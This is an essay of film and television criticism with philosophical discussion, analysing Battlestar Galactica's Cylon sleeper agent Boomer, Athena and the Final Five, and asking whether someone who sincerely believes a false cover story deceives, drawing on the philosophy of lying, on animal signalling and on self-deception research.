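The television film *The Plan* explains what Boomer was doing in the hours she could not remember. Released in October 2009, seven months after the last episode, it retells the miniseries and the first two seasons from the Cylons' side, mixing old footage with new. Jane Espenson wrote it, and Edward James Olmos, who plays Adama, directed it.

In the film, Cavil runs the Cylon agents in the fleet from Galactica's chapel. He knows that Boomer, a member of the crew, is a sleeper. When he needs her, he shows her a small wooden elephant, and a Cylon personality replaces the human one. In this state, Boomer knows she is a Cylon. She discusses her orders with Cavil and plans the attack on the water tanks herself.

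Boomer's Cylon personality is not very fanatical. Cavil had wanted Boomer to die in the sabotage, and Battlestar Wiki credits her human side with keeping her alive. When she then helps the fleet find more water, Cavil orders her to kill Adama. By now the Cylon personality loves Tyrol and cares about Adama. She interrupts Boomer's suicide attempt, so the bullet only grazes Boomer's face. To shoot Adama, she has to tell herself that she is a Centurion, as though only a metal soldier without feelings could do it. A Number Six later suggests that Boomer loved Adama and deliberately wounded him in a way he could survive.

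This last idea is generous to Boomer. She shot Adama in the chest and left him in critical condition. If she had wanted him to live, she could have aimed elsewhere. The Six was also guessing at Boomer's motives.

The film also suggests who wrote the word on the mirror. The Cylon Boomer thinks she wrote it herself, without being aware of it, as a warning to stop. But she infers this from the evidence, as viewers must, because she doesn't remember writing it. So there may be something else going on in Boomer that neither of her personalities can observe.

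Moore's series bible mentions neither the elephant nor Cavil. When he wrote it, Moore had identified only four Cylon models, Six, Doral, Leoben and Sharon, and he said the reason for Boomer's presence on Galactica would "remain a mystery for some time". Cavil did not appear until the end of the second season, long after Boomer had shot Adama. The film therefore added both her handler and her trigger to the original design.

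More importantly, the bible and the film disagree about what became of the woman who boarded the transport on Troy. In the bible, she knows her mission, falls asleep, and wakes up without that knowledge. Moore did not describe a self who stays behind and still knows, but the film has one, and Cavil can call on her whenever he likes. Moore also expected the inner conflict to come from Boomer resisting the discovery that she was a Cylon, whereas in the film it comes from her Cylon self resisting Cavil.

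The two accounts can be reconciled, with some effort, if the elephant switches off the cover program and the agent from the transport comes back. But she had never met Tyrol or Adama when she fell asleep, so to care about them she must have been able to see or remember Boomer's life on Galactica. Boomer can't see or remember the agent's life, so the cover would have to work in only one direction. The bible doesn't rule this out or suggest it.

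The film can more reasonably be treated as official than the bible, because it is part of the show and the bible was only a working document. But it is a less helpful guide to what the first-season scenes meant when Moore and his colleagues made them, because Espenson had to fit her explanation to events viewers had already seen.

### Does any part of her know?

The scenes are consistent with at least three accounts of Boomer's programming. Her sabotage might be a routine that runs without anyone being aware of it. She might have a second personality who knows everything. Or she might have only one mind, which has the knowledge but cannot access it. Which account is correct determines whether anyone in her head knows she is saying something false when she tells people she is human.

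Raymond Shaw in *The Manchurian Candidate* is a good model for the routine, since he kills and forgets without having a second self who hates the victim. Boomer's blackout before the water tanks explode and her shooting of Adama would both be of this kind. This account also fits best with her destroying the basestar, since a stored instruction to kill Adama does not depend on which side wins the war. There is also evidence that some things happen in Boomer without her taking part. The episode page for "Flesh and Bone" notes that Athena, on Caprica, has a memory of Boomer leaving Helo behind during the attack. The Cylons must have copied that memory from Boomer after she took off, without her noticing.

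A routine does not explain the Raptor incident as easily. It would have had to detect that Boomer had found water, identify this as bad for the Cylons, and act before she could report it. A clever designer might have provided for that, but no sensible designer would have made her send Tyrol to the explosives afterwards, or write a warning on her own mirror, if she did write it. The Cylons could also have stored the number eight in her, but a programme meant to protect their agents should not have let her reveal it to save Tyrol.

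A second personality would easily resolve these difficulties. Battlestar Wiki treats the episode "Water" as proof that a Cylon personality can be active without the human one knowing, and its page on the explosive *G-4* attributes the five charges planted in the tanks to Boomer's "Cylon persona." A personality that can think could plan a bombing and fight Boomer for control of the cockpit. It would also know how many Cylons were in the fleet, and if it loved Tyrol, it would have a reason to tell Baltar.

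The weakness of this account is that it can explain almost anything Boomer does. If she helps the Cylons, the hidden personality was following orders, and if she harms them, it was having doubts. Viewers have little evidence outside the film of what the hidden personality wanted, and the film's makers were free to give it whatever wishes would explain the earlier scenes.

Boomer's behavior after Cally kills her is also hard to reconcile with the film's account. She wakes in a new body among other Cylons, who treat her as a hero. She no longer has any reason to pretend to be human, so if a personality that knew it was a Cylon had been waiting inside her, it should take over now. Instead, as Battlestar Wiki recounts, Boomer insists on the name Sharon, moves back into her old apartment on Caprica, and rejects being a Cylon. She later accepts it, and even knowingly deceives people for Cavil,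 but only after a long time and a failed attempt to live in peace with humans. A defender of the film could argue that the two personalities merged when she downloaded, but then the human one seems to have been dominant.

The idea that Boomer has a single mind with suppressed knowledge is closest to the series bible. She knew the truth when she boarded the transport, so her makers had something to suppress, and Moore expected her to resist the clues intuitively. It would be difficult for her to avoid a fact so reliably without registering it in some way. In several small moments in the first season, she seems to reveal this knowledge indirectly. She jokes to Tyrol that she is a Cylon, won't answer his question about the hatch, knows how to treat the Raider and, under enough pressure, gives Baltar a number.

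All of these moments have other explanations, however, and the blood test counts against this account. People who are hiding from the truth don't usually go to a laboratory and demand it. Boomer may have gone to Baltar hoping for reassurance, which she briefly got, but she couldn't have known he would lie. An honest scientist would have told her she was a Cylon five episodes before the end of the season. "Water" is also a problem. People can avoid thinking about something painful, but they don't normally lose hours of memory, as Boomer does after planting bombs in a water tank. That requires machinery that removes memories, which brings back part of the routine.

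Judging by the first season alone, a mixture of the three accounts is more convincing than any one of them. Something carries out the sabotage and wipes Boomer's memory of it, as if she were a sleepwalker who tidied up afterwards, and she then half understands what the traces mean. This only partly explains the fight in the cockpit. The film's second personality explains it better, but the series bible doesn't mention that personality, and it doesn't appear when Boomer is reborn.

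Any of these accounts also has to allow for changes in Boomer's beliefs. During the miniseries, she has no doubt that she is human. After "Water" she is frightened, and by "Flesh and Bone" she is worried enough to ask for a test. She later sees a dozen copies of herself on the basestar, so when she walks into the command centre a short time afterwards, she has good reason to know that she is a Cylon. Unless the film is right, she still doesn't know that she is about to shoot Adama.

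## Cylons who know, and Cylons who have no mission

The copies on the basestar show Boomer that she is a Cylon, but not what she is about to do. For most of the first season she knows neither, so it is hard to tell how much harm each kind of ignorance does. Other Cylons in the series make it easier to consider the two separately. Athena knows from the start that she is a Cylon and what her orders are. Saul Tigh and four others don't know they are Cylons, but they have no orders.

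### Athena changes sides

The Cylons have not managed to have children among themselves, and they hope that one of them can have a child with a human who loves her. They choose Helo, Boomer's crewmate, who is stranded on Caprica. According to Battlestar Wiki's *Sharon Agathon*, a Number Six and some Centurions capture him, and Athena stages a rescue. Helo believes she is Boomer and has come back for him. Athena can impersonate Boomer because she has a copy of Boomer's memories.

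A fake radio signal leads the pair to a fallout shelter stocked for two. When Helo keeps looking for a way off the planet, the Cylons stage Athena's capture and plan to kill him if he doesn't try to rescue her. He tries, and the two become lovers. Her superiors then tell her to settle him in a cabin in the woods and to kill him if he tries to leave.

By now Athena loves Helo, so she disobeys and takes him to the city of Delphi to steal a ship. She can refuse because she knows there is an order. As far as the first season shows, Boomer never gets the chance to weigh the order to shoot Adama against her loyalty to him.

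Athena is slower to confess. Helo finds out when he meets another Number Eight in Delphi and concludes that the woman with him is some kind of clone. He flees, and when she catches up, she dares him to shoot her. He can only bring himself to wound her. She then tells him that she is pregnant and that she really loves him. He has every reason to doubt her after weeks of lies, but she can at least tell him which parts were lies. Boomer also tells Tyrol, when they share a cell, that her feelings for him were real. But she can't explain the shooting, and he threatens to kill her if she touches him.

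Athena's knowledge also gives her something to trade. When she reaches the fleet, Roslin orders the crew to put her out of an airlock. Athena answers that she knows where to find the Tomb of Athena, an ancient site that Roslin needs to find Earth, and Roslin puts her in a cell instead. Roslin does not take her at her word, but reasons that she will cooperate to protect Helo and the unborn child.

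During the search for the tomb, a man named Meier asks Athena to help him kill Adama and his son. She pretends to agree, then shoots Meier as he draws his gun. She tells Adama that she isn't the woman who shot him, has no hidden protocols that a signal could activate, and makes her own choices. Then she hands him her weapon.

Boomer could have sincerely made the same speech as Athena a few weeks earlier. Handing over the gun also proves little, since Boomer had destroyed an enemy warship just before she shot Adama. Athena has better grounds for confidence than Boomer had, because she remembers her real orders and has no missing hours to explain, but she can only report on the parts of her mind that she can observe.

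Athena knew she was a Cylon, but later episodes show that she did not know everything another Cylon had done to her mind. According to Battlestar Wiki's *No Exit*, the show's writers confirmed that Cavil had tampered with the other models so that they could not remember or think about the Final Five. As a Number Eight, Athena must have had this restriction when she made her speech, though the writers had probably not thought of it yet. The restriction was not a trigger and did not threaten anyone in the fleet.

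Adama comes to trust Athena over the following year because she saves Galactica from a Cylon attack and helps him plot a course away from the enemy. When he asks her to name the Cylons hiding in the fleet, she refuses, and he seems to value her more for it. After Roslin fakes the death of her baby, Athena recognizes Cavil among some survivors from Caprica and says nothing. She tells Helo that she no longer cares whether Adama trusts her. Adama can hold her silence against her because she chose it, and he sends her back to the brig.

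Most of the fleet's people later settle on a planet they call New Caprica, which the Cylons find and occupy. Adama makes Athena an officer for the rescue. She asks how he knows she won't betray him, and he says he doesn't, but "that's what trust is". She then walks into a Cylon detention centre, past Centurions who can't tell one Eight from another, and takes the launch keys for the grounded ships. Looking like another Eight had also helped her deceive Helo.

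In the detention centre, a Number Three tells Athena that her daughter is alive. Athena replies that Adama wouldn't lie to her. Her daughter is alive, but Adama hasn't lied, because Roslin had deceived him as well.

### Five people with false memories

Four of the Final Five learn what they are in "Crossroads, Part II", the third-season finale, which aired on 25 March 2007. Besides Tigh and Tyrol, they are Samuel Anders, a sports star who led the human resistance on Caprica, and Tory Foster, Roslin's aide. All four hear music that nobody around them can hear, and lines from Bob Dylan's "All Along the Watchtower" turn up in their speech. They follow the music to the same room, where they realize that they are Cylons.

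Almost immediately, an alarm sounds for an enemy attack. Foster asks what they are going to do, and Tigh tells them to report to their stations. When Tyrol reacts with disbelief, Tigh replies, as quoted on TV Tropes, that he is an officer in the Colonial Fleet, and whatever else he may be, "that's the man I want to be". Without denying that he is a Cylon, he has decided how he will behave, which is about all he can decide while knowing so little.

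The fifth is Tigh's wife, Ellen. By this point he has killed her with a poisoned drink because she betrayed the resistance on New Caprica to the Cylons. Neither of them knew she would wake up in a new body.

Viewers did not learn how the Five came to believe they were human until "No Exit", in February 2009. In that episode, Ellen is a prisoner on Cavil's ship with her memory restored, while on Galactica a bullet in Anders's brain has brought back much of his. They reveal that the Five came from Earth, where Cylons with human bodies had lived and raised children until a war destroyed them. The Five travelled to the Twelve Colonies to warn people there to treat their machines well. Their ship was slow, so the journey took about two thousand years, though far less time passed for those aboard. The first Cylon war was already under way when they arrived.

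The Five offered to help the Centurions make bodies of flesh, and to give them resurrection, if the Centurions stopped fighting. This led to eight models. Ellen made the first, Cavil, in the likeness of her father, John. The missing Number Seven was a model named Daniel. Ellen admits that she may have favoured him, and Cavil destroyed him and all his copies.

Cavil also turned on his makers. He trapped the Five in a compartment, let out the air, and put their minds into storage when they downloaded. Later he released them among the humans with their own memories blocked and false ones in place. Tigh went first, about thirty years before the attack on the Colonies, according to *A lot to sum up*, a fan's summary of the plot. Tigh remembers fighting in the first Cylon war as a young man, but he had actually helped to end it. Like Boomer, he has false memories only of the time before he was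 placed among the humans. His friendship with Adama, which began on a merchant ship some years after that war, is real.

Cavil explains himself to Ellen after they have watched a star explode. He could see it only with human eyes, and he is furious that she gave a machine such a limited body. In a commentary on the episode, transcribed in Battlestar Wiki's *Podcast:No Exit*, Moore called this "the heart of the matter" for the character. He also found it ironic that Cavil's anger at being so human comes from the human part of him.

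Ellen works out why Cavil did not simply keep the Five in storage. He wanted them to live among humans, see how cruel humans could be, and die. They would then wake with their memories back and admit that they had been wrong to make him so human. Cavil says he also wants justice for the Centurions, whom humans had kept as slaves. Battlestar Wiki infers that he fitted the newer Centurions with devices that stop them thinking for themselves, which would weaken this claim. When Boomer, who is helping to guard Ellen, asks whether she feels any remorse, Ellen says no. She believes the Five gave their creations free will and the capacity to love.

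Cavil's plan required a memory block that would end when its victim died, as Ellen's does. She wakes up screaming, grows calm as she remembers who she is, and soon politely asks a Centurion to help her out of the tank. Boomer's first awakening begins with the same fear, but she has no earlier identity to remember that could calm her.

*No Exit Notes*, a critical blog post about the episode, objects that viewers had invested in these characters before learning that they were really somebody else. Moore had tried to guard against this by telling Kate Vernon, who plays Ellen, that the woman viewers already knew should still be there once her memories returned, with more intelligence and compassion. That continuity is easier to accept for Tigh, who has three decades of real life behind him, than for someone Cavil released only recently.

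Cavil knows who the hidden Cylons are. On New Caprica he makes Ellen sleep with him in return for her husband's freedom, and Eugene Weekly's *‘Battlestar Galactica’ Countdown* (2009) points out that he knew who she was all along. Earlier, as Galactica's priest, he counsels Tyrol, who has begun to fear that he is a Cylon like Boomer. Cavil jokes that he is a Cylon himself and has never seen Tyrol at the meetings. Tyrol takes this as reassurance that neither of them is a Cylon, though Cavil knows that they both are.

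### Tigh's fear of a hidden command

Soon after he learns he is a Cylon, Tigh imagines himself in the command centre with Adama. Adama gives him an order and asks what is wrong with him, and Tigh shoots him in the eye. In *BG4*, Michael Hogan, who plays Tigh, described the scene to the show's composer, Bear McCreary, as "Tigh's worst fear". He said Tigh would be a very dangerous Cylon because nobody else aboard has as much combat experience.

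Hogan disliked the plot twist at first and thought Moore had done it just to surprise people. He played Tigh's discovery as mental illness. Tigh already lives with pain, drink and the effects of war, so hearing music that isn't there is just one more problem. This makes his position more convincing, because a man who hears a voice or a tune in his head can't easily tell whether it comes from illness or from somebody else's design.

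Tigh's fear is reasonable, because Boomer had been a loyal officer too, and he had questioned her at gunpoint after she shot Adama. He sincerely resolves to be the man he has always been, but neither sincerity nor thirty years of good service can rule out a command he can't detect.

The series never gives any of the Five such a command. None of them loses hours and finds explosives in a bag. In *The Plan*, Cavil watches them but turns to Boomer when he wants something blown up. Battlestar Wiki suggests that he could have programmed them as saboteurs but chose not to because he wanted them to suffer alongside the humans. This is an inference, but it fits his purpose well. Cavil wants his makers to admit that he was right, and an admission he had programmed into them would be worth nothing to him.

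The four learn something about themselves from the music and then decide for themselves what to do, although the way it reaches them all at once and draws them to one room is the best evidence for a hidden command. Tigh, for example, decides to go to work. Raymond Shaw, by contrast, obeys and then forgets when he sees the queen of diamonds in *The Manchurian Candidate*. In The A.V. Club's *Ronald D. Moore*, the interviewer asked about the song "that triggered the new Cylons". Moore replied, without mentioning orders, that the lyric had fascinated him for years and that he had wanted a familiar song to connect the characters' world with ours.

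Foster does later kill Cally, by then married to Tyrol, by putting her out of an airlock after Cally learns the secret. But Foster knows what she is doing, has an obvious reason for it, and hides it from Tyrol. When he finds out near the end of the series, he kills Foster.

On the night in January 2009 when viewers learned that Ellen was the final Cylon, the Los Angeles Times' *The Final Cylon speaks! Exclusive interview with Kate Vernon* described the twelve Cylons as "'Manchurian Candidate' moles waiting for activation". This was a fair guess about the Five, since "No Exit" was still a month away, but it was wrong because the Five, though unaware that they were Cylons, had no mission to activate.

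### Boomer after her first death

In "Downloaded", the second-season episode in which Boomer wakes up among the Cylons, she shows Caprica-Six a photograph of Galactica's crew. Caprica-Six is the Number Six who seduced Baltar, and the Cylons treat her and Boomer as war heroes. Boomer says that she loved these people and "didn't pretend to feel something so I could screw people over". A moment later, she calls herself a lying machine, as sure that she was a fraud as she is that her affection was real.

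The two women set out to persuade other Cylons that the attack on humanity was wrong, and they largely succeed. Boomer then helps lead the occupation of New Caprica, hoping that the two peoples can live together. According to Battlestar Wiki, she tries and fails to get Cally, the woman who killed her, released from detention and taken off an execution list. When the occupation collapses, Boomer concludes that humans and Cylons cannot coexist. She becomes Cavil's ally and lover, and votes with him against the rest of her model in a dispute that leads to civil war.

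At the end of "No Exit", Boomer appears to rebel against Cavil and flies Ellen to safety. Two episodes later, in "Someone to Watch Over Me", viewers learn that Cavil planned the escape to get Boomer aboard Galactica. He wants Athena's daughter, Hera, because the humans have destroyed the Cylons' means of resurrection and he hopes to learn from her genes how his people can survive.

Adama locks Boomer up, and the Cylons allied with the fleet want to try her for treason. When Tyrol visits her, she says she still loves him and shares with him a projection, a kind of waking dream that Cylons can enter together. In it they have a daughter and a house on the planet Picon. Tyrol believes the court will have Boomer executed, so he knocks out another Number Eight and leaves her in the cell in Boomer's place.

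Boomer beats Athena, ties her up in a toilet stall and takes her uniform. Helo mistakes Boomer for Athena, his wife. Boomer tries to put him off, then has sex with him while Athena watches from the stall. Athena had once deceived Helo in a similar way, by posing as Boomer.

Boomer then drugs Hera and hides her in a supply case. Tyrol helps load the case onto a Raptor, assuming it holds food and water for a long flight. Boomer asks him to come with her, but he declines. She tells him that whatever happens, she meant everything she said to him. He kisses her, and she leaves with the child.

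In *Play it again, Starbuck*, the television critic Maureen Ryan (2009) asked the episode's writers whether Boomer loved Tyrol or had conned him. David Weddle thought she had set out to use him, rediscovered feelings she believed were dead, and decided she had gone too far to stop. He said she did love him "in her damaged way." Bradley Thompson said Boomer might not know the answer herself, and wondered whether both could be true.

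Cylons who know what they are can have sincere feelings for the people they deceive. Boomer may be telling Tyrol the truth about her feelings, but this still helps her get the child off the ship, and she deceives him about why she came back and what is in the case. Athena's love for Helo was real even while she was letting him think she was Boomer.

Battlestar Wiki suggests that after her first death, Boomer alternates between a human personality and a Cylon one. A simpler explanation is that she changes her mind. She remembers her life on Galactica throughout, and she gives the failure on New Caprica as her reason for turning against humans.

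Boomer also changes her mind again. On the flight back to Cavil, Hera keeps crying for her mother. Boomer can't bring herself to sedate the girl a second time, so she shows her the imaginary house on Picon. Boomer still hands Hera over, in tears, but when a Number Four is about to operate on the girl, Boomer breaks his neck and carries her back to her parents. Athena then shoots Boomer, as Boomer expected.

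The table takes Boomer before her arrest, Athena from her arrival on Caprica, and the Final Five before they learn what they are.

| Case | Knows own nature | Has a hidden mission | Acts on it knowingly | Says false things sincerely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boomer, first season | Not at first; has good reason to by the shooting | Yes, and it is hidden from her too | No, unless *The Plan* is right about a second personality | Yes, that she grew up on Troy |
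| Athena | Yes | Yes, to seduce Helo, until she abandons it | Yes | Not about who she is; she lies to Helo knowingly |
| The Final Five | No | No | No mission to act on | Yes, as when Tigh says he fought in the first war |
| Boomer, after joining Cavil | Yes | Yes, to kidnap Hera | Yes | Not about her plan; her love for Tyrol may be real |

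## Can someone deceive who believes what she says?

When Athena tells Helo that she is Boomer, she is lying. Boomer also says something false when she tells a shipmate that she comes from Troy, but she isn't lying, because she believes it. Most philosophers would agree about both cases. They disagree on whether Boomer deceives the shipmate, because only some of them think that a deceiver has to know her claim is false.

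### Lying and deceiving

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), James Mahon gives the traditional definition of lying as telling another person something you believe is false, intending that person to believe it is true. The statement doesn't have to be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall", Fascist guards ask a prisoner where his comrade is hiding. The prisoner thinks the man is with his cousins, so he sends the guards to the cemetery, and they find him there. By the traditional definition, the prisoner lied even though what he said was true. What Boomer says about Troy is false, but she believes it, so by the same definition she isn't lying.

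Traditionally, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that you know or believe to be false. Deception therefore has to succeed, whereas a lie is still a lie if nobody believes it. Intentional deception does not require a statement. In an example of Kant's, a man packs a bag as though he were leaving on a trip, to catch a thief. A speaker can also deceive intentionally by saying something true, as Cavil does when he jokes to Tyrol that he himself is a Cylon.

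If the traditional definition is right, a short argument clears Boomer:

1. To deceive someone is to cause, on purpose, a belief that you take to be false.
2. Boomer believes that she is human.
3. So Boomer deceives no one when she says that she is human.

Anyone who thinks that Boomer does deceive the crew must either reject this definition or show that she doesn't believe what she says.

### Deceiving someone by mistake

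The Oxford English Dictionary defines deceiving more broadly, as causing someone to believe what is false. Mahon's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article tests this definition with two examples. In the first, a woman named Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul assumes she means C. S. Lewis. In the second, she gets the schedule wrong and tells him there is no talk on Friday. By the dictionary's definition, Steffi deceives Paul both times.

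Some philosophers accept this result. In 1977, Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan defined deceiving broadly enough to include causing a false belief unintentionally. Many others, such as Thomas Carson, would say that Steffi misleads Paul but doesn't deceive him. They use "mislead" for causing a false belief, intentionally or not.

Ordinary speech gives the broad definition some support. People say appearances deceive, and "unless I'm deceived" means only "unless I'm mistaken". The philosopher Alfred Mele once told his son that some keys were on his desk when they weren't. He argued in 1997 that in this sense he had deceived the boy. But when a traveller says his eyes deceived him, he isn't accusing anyone, so this use of the word doesn't tell us much about what one person does to another.

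On the broad definition, Boomer deceives the whole crew. So would Cally if she told a new recruit that Boomer was human, and so would Adama if he vouched for his pilot to the president. The definition therefore misses a clear difference between Boomer and the people who are simply wrong about her, since the Cylons built Boomer to make people think she was human.

### Fireflies and false eggs

Biologists have a similar problem, because they want to call some animals deceptive without attributing intentions to them or treating every animal that makes a mistake as a deceiver. A standard example is the female *Photuris* firefly, which copies the flashes that females of another group, *Photinus*, use to answer males. When a *Photinus* male comes down to mate, the *Photuris* female eats him. This looks like deception, but the female presumably has no beliefs about what the male believes.

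Brian Skyrms's *Signals* (2010) defines deception by benefit instead of intention. As Fallis and Lewis explain in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* (2019), a signal is misleading on his account if it makes something false seem more probable to the receiver, or something true less probable. It is deceptive if senders use it systematically and gain by it at the receiver's expense. The gain explains why the misleading signal recurs, so it can't be just an accident. Fallis and Lewis agree that the sender must benefit, but they don't think the receiver must lose anything, because white lies told to spare people embarrassment are still deceptive.

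Boomer's claim to be human makes something false seem more probable, but she doesn't obviously benefit from it. She gets a career and a boyfriend, but she later shoots herself in the cheek, and Cally eventually kills her. The Cylons benefit instead. Fallis and Lewis allow for some cases like this among animals, because a signal that harms the sender can still spread if it helps relatives who share the sender's genes. Treating the Cylons' war aims as Boomer's interests in the same way would be a stretch, since she spends most of the first season fighting for the humans.

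*Deception* (Artiga and Paternotte 2017) avoids this difficulty because it doesn't require anyone to benefit. It counts a state, such as a flash, a colour or a sentence, as deceptive if the state's function is to cause misinformation and it succeeds. A thing's function is the effect that explains why it exists, and it can come from a designer's intention or from natural selection. A screwdriver exists because somebody wanted a tool for driving screws, and animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, not because they thump. When Bill Clinton denied a sexual relationship that he knew he had had, the function of his denial came from his intention to make people believe it.

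This is functional deception, and intentional deception is one variety of it. Functional deception doesn't have to involve a signal. Some passion flowers have markings that resemble butterfly eggs, and butterflies whose caterpillars would eat these plants avoid them. Boomer's body works in much the same way, since it bleeds, passes medical tests and convinces people she is human before she speaks.

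Artiga and Paternotte can also distinguish deception from error. Tufted capuchin monkeys have an alarm call for predators. Low-ranking monkeys sometimes give it when there is no predator, which distracts the dominant ones and leaves more food for the callers. A monkey may also give the call because it mistakenly thinks it has seen a predator. Both false alarms misinform the group, but the mistaken one is not deception, because the call exists thanks to the times it warned of real predators.

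A human deckhand on Galactica might say he comes from Picon because his parents muddled their papers and always told him so, when he was born on Caprica. He would be as sincere and as wrong as Boomer is when she says she comes from Troy. But if people had stopped believing Boomer, the Cylons would have had a reason to give the next agent more convincing childhood memories, whereas nobody would have had a reason to revise the deckhand's story. Unlike his, Boomer's false belief exists to influence what other people think, which makes her statement functionally deceptive even though she is as sincere as he is.

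Others besides Boomer meet this test, and not all of them are dangerous. When Tigh talks about his youth in the first Cylon war, he is repeating memories that Cavil gave him. Cavil wanted Tigh to suffer among humans, not to harm them, but the plan could work only if they believed he was human. A more uncomfortable example is the two sons of the Russian agents in Massachusetts, who told people in good faith that their family was Canadian. If their parents had lied to them partly to make them more convincing, then the boys' answers were functionally deceptive too, though few people would want to call the boys deceivers.

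### A deceptive signal or a deceiver?

The example of the two boys suggests a reply on Boomer's behalf. Artiga and Paternotte define a deceptive state, and Fallis and Lewis define a deceptive signal, but the traditional definition is about a person who deceives. A forged letter is deceptive, but the postman who delivers it in good faith hasn't deceived anyone. Similarly, Boomer's statement that she is human could be deceptive without making her a deceiver.

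This distinction is clearer in the passion flower than in the firefly, where the same female flashes and eats the male. The passion flower's markings are deceptive but have no aims of their own, and the plant benefits from them. Boomer is more like the markings than the plant. Unlike a marking or a postman, she chooses her own words, but she doesn't choose the false belief they express.

In *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024), Vladimir Krstić argues that human behaviour is deceptive if and only if its function is to mislead, whatever the person intends. One of his examples is the women of Renaissance Venice who used belladonna to enlarge their pupils. Wide pupils are a sign of sexual arousal, and Krstić thinks this false sign made the women more attractive. The women didn't know this and only thought that large pupils were beautiful, so he calls them deceptive but not deceitful.

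Krstić's distinction fits Boomer quite well, but his example gives weaker support for calling her a deceiver. The women put the drops in their own eyes because they wanted the effect, even if they misunderstood why it worked. Boomer didn't choose her cover and, as far as she knows, wants nothing from it and is just telling people where she grew up.

Artiga and Paternotte later argued, in *Deception as Mimicry*, that theories built on signalling games, in which a sender knows something and a receiver has to act on what the sender transmits, encourage the wrong kind of definition. They prefer to think about deception in terms of mimicry. This suits Boomer, because the false thing about her is a whole imitation of a human life rather than one sentence. But someone still has to have arranged the imitation, and the obvious candidates are the Cylons who made her.

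The traditional definition therefore seems right about deceivers, and Boomer isn't one as long as she believes she is human. But the crew's mistake about her differs from one they might make about the deckhand from Picon, because somebody intended them to make it.

### When Boomer begins to doubt

The other way to attack the argument is to deny that Boomer believes she is human. She certainly believes it during the miniseries, but it is less clear that she still does after she finds the explosives in "Water".

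Boomer shows the explosives to nobody but Tyrol. The rest of the crew assume she knows nothing about the theft, and she lets them think so. This isn't lying by the traditional definition, which requires a statement. Whether it is deception depends on whether allowing a false belief to continue is enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chisholm and Feehan thought it was, as when parents don't correct a child who believes in Santa Claus.

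Mahon thinks that hiding part of a newspaper so that a friend won't read about an earthquake may be better described as keeping the friend in the dark than as deceiving them, because the friend ends up ignorant but not mistaken. Boomer can't use this defence, because her shipmates are mistaken about her and she knows it. By "Litmus" she is also lying to a board of inquiry about her affair with Tyrol.

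Boomer deliberately deceives the crew about the explosives and about Tyrol in the first season, but that doesn't mean she is deceiving them about being a Cylon. Someone who hides a bloodstained shirt because it looks bad may not know how the blood got there. Boomer knows that she is hiding evidence but not what it is evidence of, and Tyrol has given her an innocent explanation, that somebody is trying to frame her.

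Boomer is also hiding a suspicion, which is a harder case. Suppose someone had asked her the day before the blood test whether she was human, and she had said yes without being sure. She wouldn't have believed her answer was false, so by the traditional definition she would not have deceived anyone. Carson's slightly broader definition requires only that the deceiver not believe what he gets someone else to believe. In one of Mahon's examples, Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous. Michael seems to have deceived Gertrude, and Boomer would have deceived her questioner in the same way.

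Carson's version is better here, because people who ask such a question expect the answer to rest on more than hope. It is hard to apply to the series, however. Beliefs usually weaken by degrees, and no scene shows Boomer clearly ceasing to believe that she is human. Nobody asks her the question at the right moment, either.

Boomer comes closest to deception in "Flesh and Bone", when she tells Tyrol that she understands the captured Raider because she is a Cylon. Cavil later says almost the same thing to him. Both tell the truth as a joke, but Cavil knows it is true and wants Tyrol to think it isn't. Boomer doesn't know, and may well be trying the idea out to see how Tyrol reacts. If he had taken her seriously, he would have believed something true, so it is hard to see what she could be deceiving him about.

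Soon afterwards Boomer takes her suspicion to Baltar instead of hiding it, and he shows her the false result. For a while she has better grounds for calling herself human than almost anyone else aboard, since most people have only their memories and she also has what looks like a laboratory report. If she says she is human at this point, she is again sincere, and even reasonable.

This doesn't last. When she returns from meeting her copies on the basestar, she doesn't tell Adama what she saw. If she has accepted what it means, she is now, for the first time, deceiving him about what she is, at least by omission.

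The Cylons gave her the cover so that people would think she was human, and it serves that purpose whether or not she still believes it. But a frightened woman who asks for blood tests is less convincing than one who has never doubted that she is human, so her makers had good reason to want her to go on believing.

### Believing your own story

In his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed that natural selection could have given people a similar advantage. If animals deceive one another, those that can spot deception will do better. This in turn favours deceivers who don't know they are deceiving, since they can't give away what they don't know. Yen Lo had already said much the same about Raymond Shaw in the 1962 film *The Manchurian Candidate*.

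Trivers later developed this into a fuller theory with the psychologist William von Hippel in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011). They argue that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better. Someone who believes a false story shows none of the signs of conscious deceit. Telling the story also takes less mental effort, because there is no true story to keep separate from it. If others find out the story is false, they may be less inclined to punish someone who was sincere.

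Because Boomer believes her own story, she isn't nervous about her past and never has to rehearse it, whereas the Russian illegals had to rehearse theirs. Her sincerity doesn't protect her once the crew find out she is a Cylon, though, and Cally shoots her.

The theory has to explain how one person can be both deceiver and deceived. Von Hippel and Trivers suggest that the mind keeps some of its processes separate, so a person may have one set of memories or attitudes consciously and another unconsciously. A fact could then affect what people do without being available to them when they speak. This is close to one of the accounts of Boomer's programming, in which she has a single mind with knowledge she can't access.

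Many philosophers find self-deception puzzling for another reason. Krstić (2025) explains in *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception* that you can hardly trick yourself on purpose if you know what you are planning. Some philosophers conclude that people who deceive themselves don't intend to. A man might avoid reading about his symptoms because it upsets him, and end up wrongly believing that he is well. But then he seems to have made a mistake, and it is no longer obvious why this should be called deception.

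Moore's series bible contains a way around this problem. The woman who boarded the transport on Troy knew her mission, and if she also knew about the cover program, she was arranging for her later self to be wrong. People can do this on a small scale without special technology. You could write a false date in your diary today, count on forgetting it was false, and fool yourself next year. The agent on the transport knows the plan but the woman who wakes up doesn't, so no one has to know it and not know it at the same time.

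Some philosophers would not call even this deception, because they think a deceiver has to work by giving people misleading evidence. In an example Mahon discusses, Andrew operates on Ben's brain and makes him believe there are vampires in England. Andrew has caused a false belief, but on this view he hasn't deceived Ben. A cover program that inserts memories looks a lot like brain surgery. But Boomer treats her memory of Mr. Perkles the cat as evidence about her childhood, as anyone would, so the Cylons did give her misleading evidence by putting it directly into her head.

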